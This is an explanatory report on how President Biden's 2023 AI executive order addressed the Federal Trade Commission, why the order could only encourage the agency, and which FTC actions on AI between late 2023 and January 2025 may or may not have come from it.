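# The Federal Trade Commission and President Biden's 2023 Executive Order on AI (Executive Order 14110)

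## What the order asked of the FTC and why it could not command it

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal competition and consumer protection law across most of the US economy. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence (AI), which encouraged the FTC to consider using its powers to keep AI markets competitive and to protect consumers and workers from harms that AI makes possible. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, and it cannot give an agency powers that Congress has not given it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

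The FTC typically has five commissioners, three from the president's party and two from the other, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. They serve seven-year terms. When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". That limit still applied in 2023, but the Supreme Court has since struck it down, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) reports.

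### The powers Biden pointed to

Biden referred only to the FTC's "existing authorities", so his request covered those powers and nothing more. The FTC's (2025) account of its enforcement powers sets out the legal steps for each.

The FTC's core authority is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive acts or practices. To bring a case, the commissioners need "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. They can then ask a federal court for an injunction or issue a complaint, which an administrative law judge tries and the full commission can review. A company can instead settle the case without admitting liability by accepting a binding consent order. The FTC normally takes public comments on a consent order for 30 days before making it final. A company that later violates the order owes a civil penalty for each violation.

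Section 6(b) of the same Act lets the FTC order companies to answer written questions about their business and their dealings with other firms. In a 6(b) study, the FTC uses that power to learn how a market works, without alleging wrongdoing, and it may publish part of what it learns. Companies can petition to narrow or quash an order. If they fail to answer, the FTC can go to court, and daily penalties start 30 days after a notice of default.

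The FTC can also write rules. A consumer protection rule, under Section 18, defines particular practices as unfair or deceptive for everyone. Before starting, the FTC must have reason to believe that the practices are "prevalent", and it must offer informal hearings at which interested parties have limited rights of cross-examination. The process is burdensome, but unlike in an ordinary Section 5 case, a company that knowingly breaks a finished rule faces civil penalties the first time, with no earlier order needed.

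A competition rule would do the same for an unfair method of competition. The section 18 hearings do not apply to such a rule; the FTC publishes a proposal, takes comments and votes on a final text. But lawyers dispute whether the FTC has the authority to issue competition rules. Section 18 covers only unfair or deceptive practices, so the FTC must rely on a single general sentence in section 6(g) about making rules to carry out the Act. Foley's *Takeaways From President Trump’s Revocation of Biden-Era Executive Order on Competition* notes that courts later found the FTC's best-known attempt, a ban on non-compete clauses in employment contracts, to be unlawful.

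The FTC does not need a president's permission to use these powers, which are not specific to AI. In October 2023 the FTC could already sue an AI company, question it or propose a rule that would bind it.

### The wording of the request

The order's official text is published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Under section 5.3(a), on competition, the head of each agency that develops AI policies and regulations "shall use their authorities", as appropriate and consistent with the law, to promote competition. Examples include addressing concentrated control of key inputs, stopping unlawful collusion, keeping dominant firms from disadvantaging competitors, and opening opportunities for small businesses. Section 2(b), an earlier statement of policy, lists the key inputs as semiconductors, computing power, cloud storage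 and data.

The order uses a different verb for the FTC, which "is encouraged to consider, as it deems appropriate", whether to use its existing authorities, including its rulemaking authority under the FTC Act. The stated aims are fair competition in "the AI marketplace" and protection for consumers and workers.

With that phrase, Biden encouraged the FTC to consider whether to use one of its powers, and left it to judge whether considering this was appropriate. He did not tell it to use a power or make a rule. Under a literal reading, the commissioners could have satisfied the request by discussing AI at a single meeting and deciding to do nothing, without leaving any public trace.

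The order also mentions workers, but the FTC describes its two primary missions as protecting competition and protecting consumers. Anything it did for workers under existing law would have to fit one of those missions, for instance as a case against employers who restrict competition for labour.

Section 8(a) is broader and more helpful in practice. In it, Biden encouraged all independent regulatory agencies to consider using their "full range of authorities" to protect consumers from fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy. He again included rulemaking, but also the option of explaining how existing regulations and guidance already apply to AI. The Federal Register text gives two examples. An agency might clarify a company's duty to vet and monitor the AI services it buys from others, or what the agency expects of companies that have to explain how they use AI models. An agency can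 issue such guidance in weeks, while a consumer protection rule takes far longer.

Section 7.1(a)(ii) required the Attorney General to have the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division convene the heads of federal civil rights offices within 90 days to discuss discrimination by automated systems. For civil rights offices inside independent regulatory agencies, the order again only encouraged attendance. Section 12 created a White House AI Council to coordinate policy and named 28 officials to it besides its chair. The head of the FTC was not among them, though the chair could "designate or invite" the heads of independent regulatory agencies to take part.

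### Why "shall" stopped short of the FTC

Section 3(a) of the order takes its definition of "agency" from 44 U.S.C. 3502(1), part of a law on federal paperwork, but excludes independent regulatory agencies. The definition in the U.S. Code (2013) includes "any independent regulatory agency", along with executive departments, military departments and government corporations. Section 3502(5) names 19 independent regulatory agencies, including the FTC, the Federal Reserve Board and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and adds any similar body that a statute designates. Under the order's narrower definition, the "shall" that opens section 5.3(a) binds the Department of Commerce but not the FTC.

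A reader who skips the definitions can easily miss that the order does not command the FTC. The FTC sentence begins with "In particular", which makes the FTC sound like the leading example of the agencies Biden had just commanded. At least one legal commentary, JD Supra's *Executive Order on AI*, overstates the order by describing it as "directing" the FTC to exercise its antitrust authority over AI.

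The definition is only a drafting device, though, and the reason for it is how Congress set up these agencies. Executive agencies are under direct presidential control, while Congress typically designs independent ones to be comparatively free of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer*. Independent agencies usually have a multi-member board whose members are protected from removal without cause. The president could immediately fire a cabinet secretary who ignored a "shall" in the order, but in 2023 he could not fire an FTC commissioner for ignoring his request, so he could only encourage the agency to act.

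Biden treated other independent agencies the same way. In one sentence of section 7.3(c), on tenant screening and housing advertisements, the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development "shall" issue guidance within 180 days, while the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau "is encouraged to" do so. In section 8(e), the Federal Communications Commission is "encouraged to consider" actions including rules against AI-assisted robocalls. This wording was a convention, and a president could depart from it. Trump did so in a later order, *Ensuring Truthful Advertising of Products Claiming to Be Made in America*, writing that the FTC "shall consider issuing proposed regulations".

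The order's requests to the FTC were vague even compared with its other encouragements to agencies. The housing provision had a date, and the robocall provision had a definite subject. Neither section 5.3(a) nor section 8(a) gave the FTC a deadline or required it to report back to anyone. Under section 6, by contrast, the Secretary of Labor had 180 days to publish best practices for employers on AI and employees' well-being, with a list of topics to cover.

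Section 13 contains the standard closing terms of an executive order, which confirm that the request had little legal weight. Officials had to carry out the order consistently with applicable law and within available appropriations, so it gave the FTC no new authority or money. It also created no right enforceable in court against the government, so no consumer group or rival firm could sue the FTC for ignoring the request. Another clause preserves the authority that the law grants to "an executive department or agency". On a strict reading, "agency" excludes the FTC there too, but this does not affect the FTC's authority, because a president cannot expand or narrow a statute by order, and Biden did not try to.

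### The 2021 competition order

Biden had used similarly soft wording in Executive Order 14036 of 9 July 2021, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Competition in the American Economy* (2021). He encouraged the FTC chair to enforce the antitrust laws "fairly and vigorously", to review the guidelines by which the government judges mergers, and to consider working with the other commissioners on a rule against the unfair use of non-compete clauses. The order also listed other areas for possible rules, including data collection and surveillance, restrictions on repair, and competition in large online marketplaces. Biden was firmer with Cabinet departments, giving the Secretary of the Treasury, for example, 120 days to report on competition in beer, wine and spirits.

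In 2021, Biden also only "encouraged" the Attorney General, a cabinet member he could dismiss at will, to enforce the antitrust laws and review the merger guidelines. The verb may therefore reflect some reluctance to direct law enforcement, as well as respect for independent agencies.

The 2021 request was stronger than the 2023 one. It identified particular documents to revise and practices to consider banning, so outsiders could later check whether the FTC had acted on each one. The 2023 order named no documents or practices for the FTC. The 2021 order also provided that the chair of a new White House Competition Council "shall invite" the FTC chair to participate, while the 2023 order made an invitation to the AI Council optional.

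Some of what Biden's 2021 order encouraged did happen. Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Sweeping Competition Executive Order* reported that the FTC chair and the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division had announced a review of the merger guidelines. The FTC also went on to adopt the non-compete ban that the courts rejected. It might have taken both steps without the order. When Trump revoked the order in August 2025, the FTC, by then under new leadership, complained that the order had "encouraged top-down competition regulations", using the same verb Biden had used.

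### A call to action or an invitation to overreach

The first reactions to the 2023 request gave it much more weight than its wording suggests. In a January 2024 paper for the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation, a legal group, Katherine Monks Bleicher and Stephen Groh of the law firm Mayer Brown called the order "a public call to action for the FTC". They wrote that Biden "could not be more clear" about the FTC's role in regulating the AI industry.

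Critics of regulation also took the request seriously, and disliked it. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, responded on the day Biden signed the order. His *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage* called it a "green light" for the FTC and a possible "open-ended invitation" to harass AI innovators. Americans for Prosperity's *News round-up* accurately summarised the clause as encouraging the FTC to use existing authorities and consider new rules. The group objected because it considered the FTC under its chair, Lina Khan, hostile to the technology sector. In testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2024, Thierer argued that the order "pushes" the FTC to police AI more aggressively and helps make possible a new regulatory regime without express authority from Congress.

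The text gives some support to the call-to-action reading. Section 5.3(a) mentions no other independent agency, and Biden chose to bring up rulemaking, the most far-reaching of the FTC's powers. But the Washington Legal Foundation paper's account is clear partly because it omits the words that determine how much Biden was asking for. It starts quoting the clause at "whether to exercise" and uses its own verb, "decide", in place of the words about encouragement, consideration and what the FTC deems appropriate.

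Thierer's objection is weakest on legal authority. The same R Street Institute piece concedes that the FTC already has broad powers over unfair and deceptive practices in all markets, and asking the agency to consider using those powers does not extend them. A footnote to the testimony describes an executive order as "simply a statement of direction by a sitting president to his agencies", and under section 3(a) the FTC was not one of the agencies Biden was directing. A stronger basis for the worry, which Thierer does not mention, is that Biden invoked the FTC's "rulemaking authority" for both fair competition and consumer protection, without separating the power that section 18 plainly grants from the disputed power to make competition rules. If the FTC had responded by making competition rules, its legal authority would have been doubtful, and the order could not have strengthened it.

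The request did send a political signal, but the FTC hardly needed one. Bleicher and Groh point out in the Washington Legal Foundation paper that the agency had publicly committed itself to policing competition in AI before Biden signed the order. They cite a May 2023 opinion article by Khan and a June 2023 staff post on generative AI.

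## How the FTC cited the order and how to tell whether an action came from it

In the nearly fifteen months between the signing of the order and its revocation, the FTC did a good deal of work on AI, and outsiders often credited the order for it. But the FTC was already working on AI in October 2023, so an action that followed the order could easily have had another cause. Four questions help to tell the difference:

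1. Does the FTC cite the order in the document?
2. Had the FTC begun the work before 30 October 2023?
3. Did Biden ask for that kind of step?
4. Did the FTC or the White House credit the order?

A citation of the order is the best evidence that an action came from it, because agencies acting on a presidential order often say so on record. For example, when the Justice Department convened the government's civil rights offices in January 2024, it said it was acting "as directed by" Biden's order. If work began before the order was issued, that is strong evidence that the order didn't cause it, although a president can speed up work that is already under way.

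Comparing an FTC action with what Biden asked for is mainly useful for ruling out a connection to the order, because sections 5.3(a) and 8(a) are so broad that almost anything the FTC did about AI would fit them. The FTC's own account of whether an action came from the order is better evidence than the White House's, because the FTC knows why it acted and the White House had an interest in showing results.

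### Citations in the FTC's own documents

A web search found no FTC documents that cite the order. The agency's speeches, testimony and Federal Register notices were not checked individually, so some may cite it in passing.

*Technology is at an Inflection Point*, which lists the FTC's technology work from June 2021 to January 2025, also does not mention the order in any entry. The list includes lawsuits, rules and staff blog posts, and many entries concern AI, such as the study of AI partnerships. Where the FTC explains why it acted, it gives other reasons. For instance, it attributes its proposed rule against impersonating individuals to surging complaints and public outcry.

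This silence suggests that the order had no influence, but does not prove it. An independent agency has some reason to present its work as its own idea. The list also runs up to the month Trump revoked the order, when the FTC had little to gain from citing it.

### What the White House claimed

The White House published progress reports on the order after 90, 150, 180 and 270 days, and after a year. The first, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024), names no FTC action in its main text, but it came with a table of activities that agencies had completed "in response to the Executive Order".

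Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute that tracked the order's implementation clause by clause until June 2024, quotes two FTC entries from these reports. The 90-day report lists the FTC's December 2023 proposal to tighten its rule on children's online privacy. The 150-day report, the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy* (2024), lists the proposal on AI impersonation. Stanford HAI places both under section 8(a), the general request to independent agencies. It had found no White House statement for section 5.3(a), which names the FTC, by the end of May 2024.

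The main text of the three later White House reports mentions no FTC action. These are the 180-day report, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024); the 270-day report, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024); and the anniversary report, *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). The last two also had tables, but Stanford HAI had stopped updating its tracker by then, so the tracker can't be used to check whether the tables included the FTC.

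The FTC may have a low profile in the reports because they concentrate on tasks with deadlines, and Biden had given the FTC none. The agency's independence alone does not explain this, since in the anniversary report the White House credits the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, also an independent regulatory agency, with approving a rule on algorithms that value homes.

The two entries that did name the FTC are weak evidence that the order caused anything, because both projects grew out of earlier work. The children's privacy proposal would write parts of the FTC's May 2022 policy statement on education technology into the rule. The law firm newsletter *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (Mintz, 2024) reports this, yet states that the FTC announced the proposal "pursuant to this order". It uses the same phrase for a Commerce Department proposal on cloud computing,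 which Biden had ordered. The children's privacy proposal does fit section 8(a), which mentions threats to privacy, but none of the provisions that Mintz describes is specific to AI. They cover such things as targeted advertising, notifications that prompt children to keep using a service, and how long companies may keep children's data.

The impersonation proposal came from a rulemaking that the FTC first announced in December 2021, according to Mintz's *Proposed FTC Rule Would Hold AI Companies Liable for “Deepfake” Impersonation Scams* (2024). The FTC attributed the proposal to public comments on the earlier rule.

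Stanford HAI was more careful than Mintz, but it also gave the order some credit based on subject and timing. It noted that the FTC's inquiry into AI partnerships "does not explicitly reference EO 14110", yet took the inquiry as a sign that implementation of section 5.3(a) had started. It also called the clause a "requirement", though it was not one for the FTC. The inquiry is certainly the kind of step Biden had in mind, but the tracker does not show whether the FTC would have taken it without the order.

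### What the FTC was already doing

In November 2023, within weeks of the signing, FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya, a Democrat whom Biden had appointed, spoke at an event held by the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies. Communications Daily's *Bedoya* paraphrases him as saying that the order contained no recommendations for the FTC that the agency wasn't already exploring.

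Bedoya added that he had already been focusing on competition, data dominance and bias, all of which appear in the order. He was particularly interested in AI's effects on labour, and he expected Section 5 to be key to AI-related labour claims in the entertainment industry. The FTC could help workers this way without a new law, and Bedoya based the idea on the 1914 Act rather than on Biden's request.

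Bedoya was speaking for himself, and "exploring" a subject falls well short of voting to act on it. The order could still have made AI a higher priority for the agency. But he had no obvious motive to play down an initiative of the president who had appointed him, and the FTC's earlier statements support what he said.

The clearest of these is a joint statement on AI and other automated systems from April 2023, six months before the order. Khan issued it with officials from the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. They pledged to enforce existing law against harms from such systems, including illegal discrimination. In the press release, the FTC noted that all four agencies had voiced concerns about automated systems before. Khan promised to use "the full scope of our legal authorities" and said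 there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

Much of what Biden later asked for in section 8(a) is already there. The FTC may even have influenced the White House, though Bedoya did not claim that much.

In its anniversary report, the White House counted among the order's results that five more agencies had joined "a 2023 pledge" to uphold America's commitment to fairness, equality and justice. This appears to be the statement the FTC had signed, since the FTC's April 2023 press release used nearly the same words. The new signatories may well have joined because of the order, but the FTC signed before the order was issued.

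### The Copyright Office comment

The FTC's comment to the US Copyright Office on generative AI is dated 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed the order. The FTC announced the comment in November, so a reader going by the press release date might mistake it for the agency's first response to the order.

The comment's wording is similar to the order's, which makes the mistake easier. The FTC warns of potential harm to "consumers, workers, and small businesses", and section 5.3(a) of the order covers all three groups. The FTC also promises to use "the full range of its authorities", which is almost exactly the phrase in section 8(a).

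But the FTC was answering the Copyright Office's request for public views on AI and copyright. The comment also draws on a roundtable the FTC had held earlier in October with people in creative professions about AI's effect on their work, so the agency must have been preparing the comment before the order came out. In its press release, the FTC attributes the comment to the Copyright Office's request and does not mention one from Biden. The wording the comment shares with the order is also weak evidence, since Khan had used very similar language in April.

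The FTC also chose the substance of the comment itself, as Biden had not asked it for anything on copyright. The FTC argued that conduct that may violate copyright law can also be an unfair method of competition or an unfair or deceptive practice, for example when consumers mistake an AI-generated song for a particular musician's work.

### The FTC's plan for its own use of AI

The best-documented link between the order and an FTC action concerns the software that the agency's own staff use. Section 10.1(b) of the order called for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' budgets and management, to issue guidance on how the government uses AI. OMB issued that guidance in March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10, which the White House described as delivering on "a core component" of the order. In September 2024, the FTC produced a plan for following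 the memorandum.

The memorandum required every agency it covered to appoint a chief AI officer by 27 May 2024 and publish a plan by 27 September, according to Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*. Of the 266 federal agencies they examined, only 55 had published a plan or a written statement on their AI use by 20 October.

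In *Federal Trade Commission Compliance Plan for OMB Memoranda M-24-10*, Gray (2024), the agency's chief AI officer, refers throughout to the memorandum and never to the order that led to it, so a search for the order's name would miss the plan. The plan has other indirect links to the order. Gray writes that the FTC will use the AI Talent Surge, a federal hiring drive that the order launched, and that it takes part in the Chief AI Officers' Council, which the White House lists among the order's results.

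Even here the order was not the only cause. The AI in Government Act of 2020 had already required OMB to publish guidance on AI, and Wang and colleagues report that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in 2023 that OMB had still not done so. Biden's order evidently led OMB to finish the overdue guidance and shaped its contents. Without the order, the FTC might have written a similar plan later.

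The plan also shows that the FTC did more than M-24-10 required. The memorandum required AI governance boards only at the 24 agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, which are the cabinet departments and other large agencies. The FTC is not one of them. Gray acknowledges that the memorandum "does not mandate" a board there, but says the agency thought it "prudent" to have informed staff from different disciplines examine the benefits and risks of AI in its operations.

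This step took little work because an earlier law on government data had already required all federal agencies to set up a similar team. The FTC gave the job to its existing Data Governance Board and renamed it the Data and AI Governance Board. Its members include the bureaus that handle competition, consumer protection and economics, along with the agency's lawyers, privacy staff and technologists. The plan can be traced to the order through M-24-10. The board was the FTC's choice, although the memorandum clearly prompted it.

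The plan's practical stakes were modest. According to Gray, the FTC had no AI code or models of its own, only commercial products, and none of its AI tools affected anyone's rights or safety. Staff could use generative AI tools that met the agency's privacy and security standards, but could not enter nonpublic data into models that might train on it. The plan imposed no duty on any AI company and did nothing directly for competition, consumers or workers, the concerns Biden had asked the FTC to consider.

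### Senator Cruz's questions about staffing

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, suspected that the order had also affected the FTC's staffing. On 1 July 2024 he wrote to Khan about staffing "in light of" the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He asked how many people the agency had hired for AI work since October 2023, how many existing employees it had given such work, and who was there on loan from outside organisations.

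Cruz's argument began with the White House's announcement in April 2024 that agencies had completed every task due within 180 days, even though the government had hired only about 150 people into AI roles. He asked who had done the work and suggested that outside groups with their own interests might be paying for some of the staff. He also noted that the FTC had asked Congress to fund ten posts to deal with emerging technology, such as AI, in advertising and marketing, without disclosing how many of its staff already worked on AI.

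This reasoning applies much better to the Commerce Department than to the FTC. Cruz conceded in his first footnote that the order "encourages" independent agencies like the FTC to take on these tasks "but does not provide deadlines". The FTC therefore did not need a burst of hiring to meet deadlines. Cruz also cites no evidence that the FTC had asked for the ten posts because of the order.

He asked for answers by 15 July and noted that the FTC had not yet responded to earlier questions from committee staff. The committee's published copy of the letter includes no reply. Even a full reply might not have shown how many people the FTC hired because of the order, since a count of everyone hired since October 2023 would include people it would have hired anyway. The agency had opened its Office of Technology in February 2023, eight months before the order, to bring in engineers, data scientists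 and other experts.

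## What the FTC did on AI between the order and January 2025

The FTC's main competition work on AI after the order was a study of the deals between cloud companies and AI developers. It did more on consumer protection. It adopted two new rules and a simpler way to demand information, and it brought a group of cases against companies that sold or advertised AI. Most of this work grew out of projects that began before the order.

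### The AI partnerships study

On 25 January 2024, the FTC began a study of investments in AI developers by sending 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which owns Google, run the largest cloud services, renting out computing power and storage. Each had invested in Anthropic or OpenAI, which develop AI models. The FTC asked for the investment agreements, the reasons behind them and the companies' own analyses of how the deals would affect competition. All three sitting commissioners voted for the study.

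The companies supplied information until September 2024. Staff published their findings on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump revoked the order, in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The staff report covers three partnerships and gives these publicly reported sums:

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
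|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff call this arrangement "circular spending" because much of the money a cloud company invests comes back to it as payment for computing. The investor also risks less than the headline sum suggests. One cloud company reasoned internally that it could resell the equipment or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

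The cloud companies invested in return for equity or a right to profits, a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, consultation or exclusivity rights. At least one agreement effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model on its own before offering it on its partner's cloud. The developers got discounted computing. Some discounts were far larger than those the cloud companies advertised, but staff could not compare them with what other big customers had negotiated privately.

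Staff then considered how these terms might affect competition. An investor that also sells computing power has a reason to favour the developer it has a stake in and limit supply to others. Staff did not accuse any company of doing this, but they found evidence that computing power was scarce. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of capacity, though staff did not know whether that was still true. Exclusive terms could also deprive smaller cloud companies of the large customers they need to grow, which would leave developers with fewer suppliers.

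Staff had less evidence about engineering talent. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, and a respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Staff did not conclude whether the partnerships would concentrate scarce AI specialists in a few firms.

Lock-in has both contractual and technical causes. OpenAI had publicly named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider, and Anthropic had reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. A developer that wants to leave may also have to rewrite software designed for one type of chip, and Amazon and Google offer their own AI chips only through their own clouds. Moving also takes time. OpenAI's public code suggests that it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the companies announced their partnership in July 2019.

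The findings on sensitive information are the best supported, because they rest on documents that the companies had to hand over. Cloud companies gained access to sensitive information from their AI partners, including models, development methods, revenue figures and customer numbers, while building AI products that might compete with those partners' products. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need.

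Staff did not conclude that any company had broken the law or that the partnerships had harmed competition. They did not define an antitrust market, and they warned against applying their findings to other partnerships. Judging the partnerships' effects would require evidence from companies outside the study. By then, Britain's competition authority had investigated both of Anthropic's partnerships and closed the cases.

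The order did little to prompt the study, although section 5.3(a) invites this kind of inquiry. In a blog post about the report, FTC staff trace the study to concerns about the partnerships and describe earlier work on cloud computing, including a request for public comments in March 2023 and a panel that May. In the report, they add that they wanted to fill gaps left by press coverage in late 2023. They cite Biden's order in the first footnote, but only for its definition of generative AI.

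### The partial dissents

All five commissioners voted to let staff publish the report, according to the FTC, but the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from its fifth section, which covers the partnerships' possible effects.

In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) welcomed the factual findings, saying that Congress, state officials and the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. But he thought a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about those deals. He called the fifth section speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

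The staff's own caveats support Ferguson's view that the evidence was limited. The section is still worth reading because it also contains facts, such as the cloud company's admission that it was turning start-ups away. Ferguson also wrote that the FTC must stop large technology firms from controlling AI developers to blunt a competitive threat, while avoiding regulation that could "strangle this nascent technology in its cradle".

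Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared these concerns but said the report left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI markets. She also suggested future study of whether contracts between such companies might include terms that restrict free speech in consumer products. She did not claim that the three partnerships contained such terms.

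### No competition rule for AI

The FTC did not propose a competition rule for AI, although Biden had mentioned its rulemaking authority. The partnerships study could have supplied evidence for one, but staff finished it in the last days of Biden's presidency. They did not suggest a rule in their blog post, which ends with six topics for further research, such as the effect of fees for moving data out of a cloud.

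By then, a federal court in Texas had made any such rule much riskier. In April 2024 the FTC voted three to two, with Ferguson and Holyoak against, to ban non-compete clauses, which stop workers from joining or starting a rival business after they leave a job. Ryan, a tax services firm, challenged the ban in *Ryan LLC v. FTC*, and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, joined the case. On 20 August 2024, about two weeks before the ban was due to take effect, Judge Ada Brown set it aside nationwide.

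Brown's main reason was that the FTC had no authority to issue the ban. She read the general sentence in section 6(g) as a "housekeeping" provision that lets the FTC organise its own work but not write binding competition rules for businesses. She noted that Congress had set no penalty for breaking a rule made under it. She also found the ban arbitrary because the FTC had not justified prohibiting nearly all non-compete clauses or properly considered narrower alternatives.

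The FTC might have met the second objection with a narrow, well-supported rule on AI, but it would still have faced the first, since any competition rule would have to rest on the same sentence. The FTC's authority remained an open question because a district court's decision does not bind other courts. A federal judge in Pennsylvania had sided with the FTC on its authority in July, and the FTC appealed Brown's decision. But a company that disliked a new AI rule could also have challenged it in Texas.

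The decision did not affect consumer protection rules under section 18 or the FTC's power to sue individual companies for unfair methods of competition. The FTC also proposed no AI rule in the ten months before August 2024, which the decision cannot explain. More likely reasons are that the agency was still collecting basic facts about the market and already had one contested competition rule to finish and defend.

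### Faster demands for information

In its first notable step after the order, the FTC voted 3-0 on 21 November 2023 to approve a resolution on AI investigations. For ten years, the resolution lets staff use civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, in non-public investigations of products that use AI or are claimed to use or detect it. The FTC says it uses these demands in both competition and consumer protection cases.

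According to Foley & Lardner's *FTC Weighs in on Threats to Competition from Artificial Intelligence*, a single commissioner can now approve a demand that would otherwise need the agreement of a majority. The resolution makes investigations easier to pursue but places no new restrictions on AI companies.

The FTC approved a resolution on compulsory process for AI-related products and services three weeks after the order, the most suggestive timing of any of its actions. The National Law Review's *FTC Approves Compulsory Process for AI-related Products and Services* (2023) described the resolution as part of a broader push by the Biden administration. The FTC's announcement does not mention the order or indicate when staff began preparing the resolution. The order may have prompted or hastened it, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

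### Rules on impersonation and fake reviews

The FTC did use its rulemaking authority to protect consumers. On 15 February 2024 it finished a rule under section 18 against impersonating businesses and government agencies, such as by faking an email address or a government seal. *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024) calls it the first brand-new rule of this type since 1980. The rule applies whether or not a scammer uses AI. The FTC had already held the hearing on it in May 2023, so the order cannot have caused the rule.

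The FTC had its own motive for writing such rules. In April 2021, the Supreme Court had sharply limited the agency's ability to make companies return money to consumers in ordinary Section 5 cases. The FTC explained that a final rule lets it go straight to federal court to seek that money.

On the same day, the FTC proposed to extend the rule to the impersonation of individuals and to companies that supply the tools for impersonation. This proposal is more relevant to AI because AI makes it cheap to clone the voice of a relative or a celebrity. A supplier would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use its product for illegal impersonation. Khan gave the example of a developer whose software is designed to make deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) of tax officials.

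An earlier draft of the supplier provision, from 2022, had no explicit knowledge requirement. The Federal Register's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) reports that most commenters on the provision supported it but wanted changes, and that several feared it would punish companies that did not know what their customers were doing. The FTC left the provision out of the final rule and proposed the narrower version instead, but had adopted neither extension by January 2025. The order may have encouraged the FTC to emphasise AI in the proposal, but the agency had already asked for comments on both individuals and suppliers in 2021.

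The FTC announced its rule against fake reviews, also issued under section 18, in August 2024. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Announces Final Rule Banning Fake Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) lists AI-generated reviews as an example of reviews attributed to people who do not exist. The rule also covers many practices that don't require AI, such as paying for positive reviews, using threats to suppress negative ones and selling fake followers. All five commissioners voted for it.

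The FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials took effect on 21 October 2024, with penalties of up to $51,744 per violation (Morgan Lewis, *FTC Issues Final Rule on Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, 2024). The order does not appear to have led to this rule either, because the FTC began the rulemaking in November 2022 and published its proposal in June 2023, before the order was issued.

### Operation AI Comply

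On 25 September 2024, the FTC (2024) announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024) lists the targets as DoNotPay, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine and Rytr. The FTC relied mainly on Section 5, along with some existing rules.

Four of the cases concern false promises that used AI as part of the sales pitch. DoNotPay had advertised a chatbot with the expertise of a human lawyer. It agreed to pay $193,000, according to PPC Land's *FTC launches Operation AI Comply to combat deceptive AI claims and schemes*. Ascend, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine promised paying customers income from online shops. The FTC alleged that Ascend alone had defrauded consumers of at least $25 million.

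PPC Land also lists earlier FTC cases involving AI. The FTC sued Automators, another seller of online shops, in August 2023, before the order. In December 2023, it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition in its shops without reasonable safeguards.

Commenting on the September cases, Khan repeated her point from April 2023 that AI is not exempt from existing law (The Washington Times, 2024). Operation AI Comply fits Biden's request to protect consumers from fraud, but it continued a policy the FTC had announced before he made that request.

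### The dispute over Rytr

The Rytr case was different because the FTC did not accuse the company of lying to its customers. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 functions, for tasks such as drafting emails and song lyrics. From April 2021, one function wrote customer reviews after a user chose a tone and entered a few keywords or a product title.

The FTC's majority alleged in its analysis for the Federal Register (2024) that these reviews often contained details that would deceive shoppers and would "almost certainly be false" for the users who posted them. The complaint charged under Section 5 that Rytr had given its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive others, and that it had acted unfairly by offering a service with little or no legitimate use. The majority's best evidence was that some subscribers had generated more reviews than any ordinary customer could honestly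 write. The complaint cited 24 subscribers who had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and 114 who had each generated more than 1,000.

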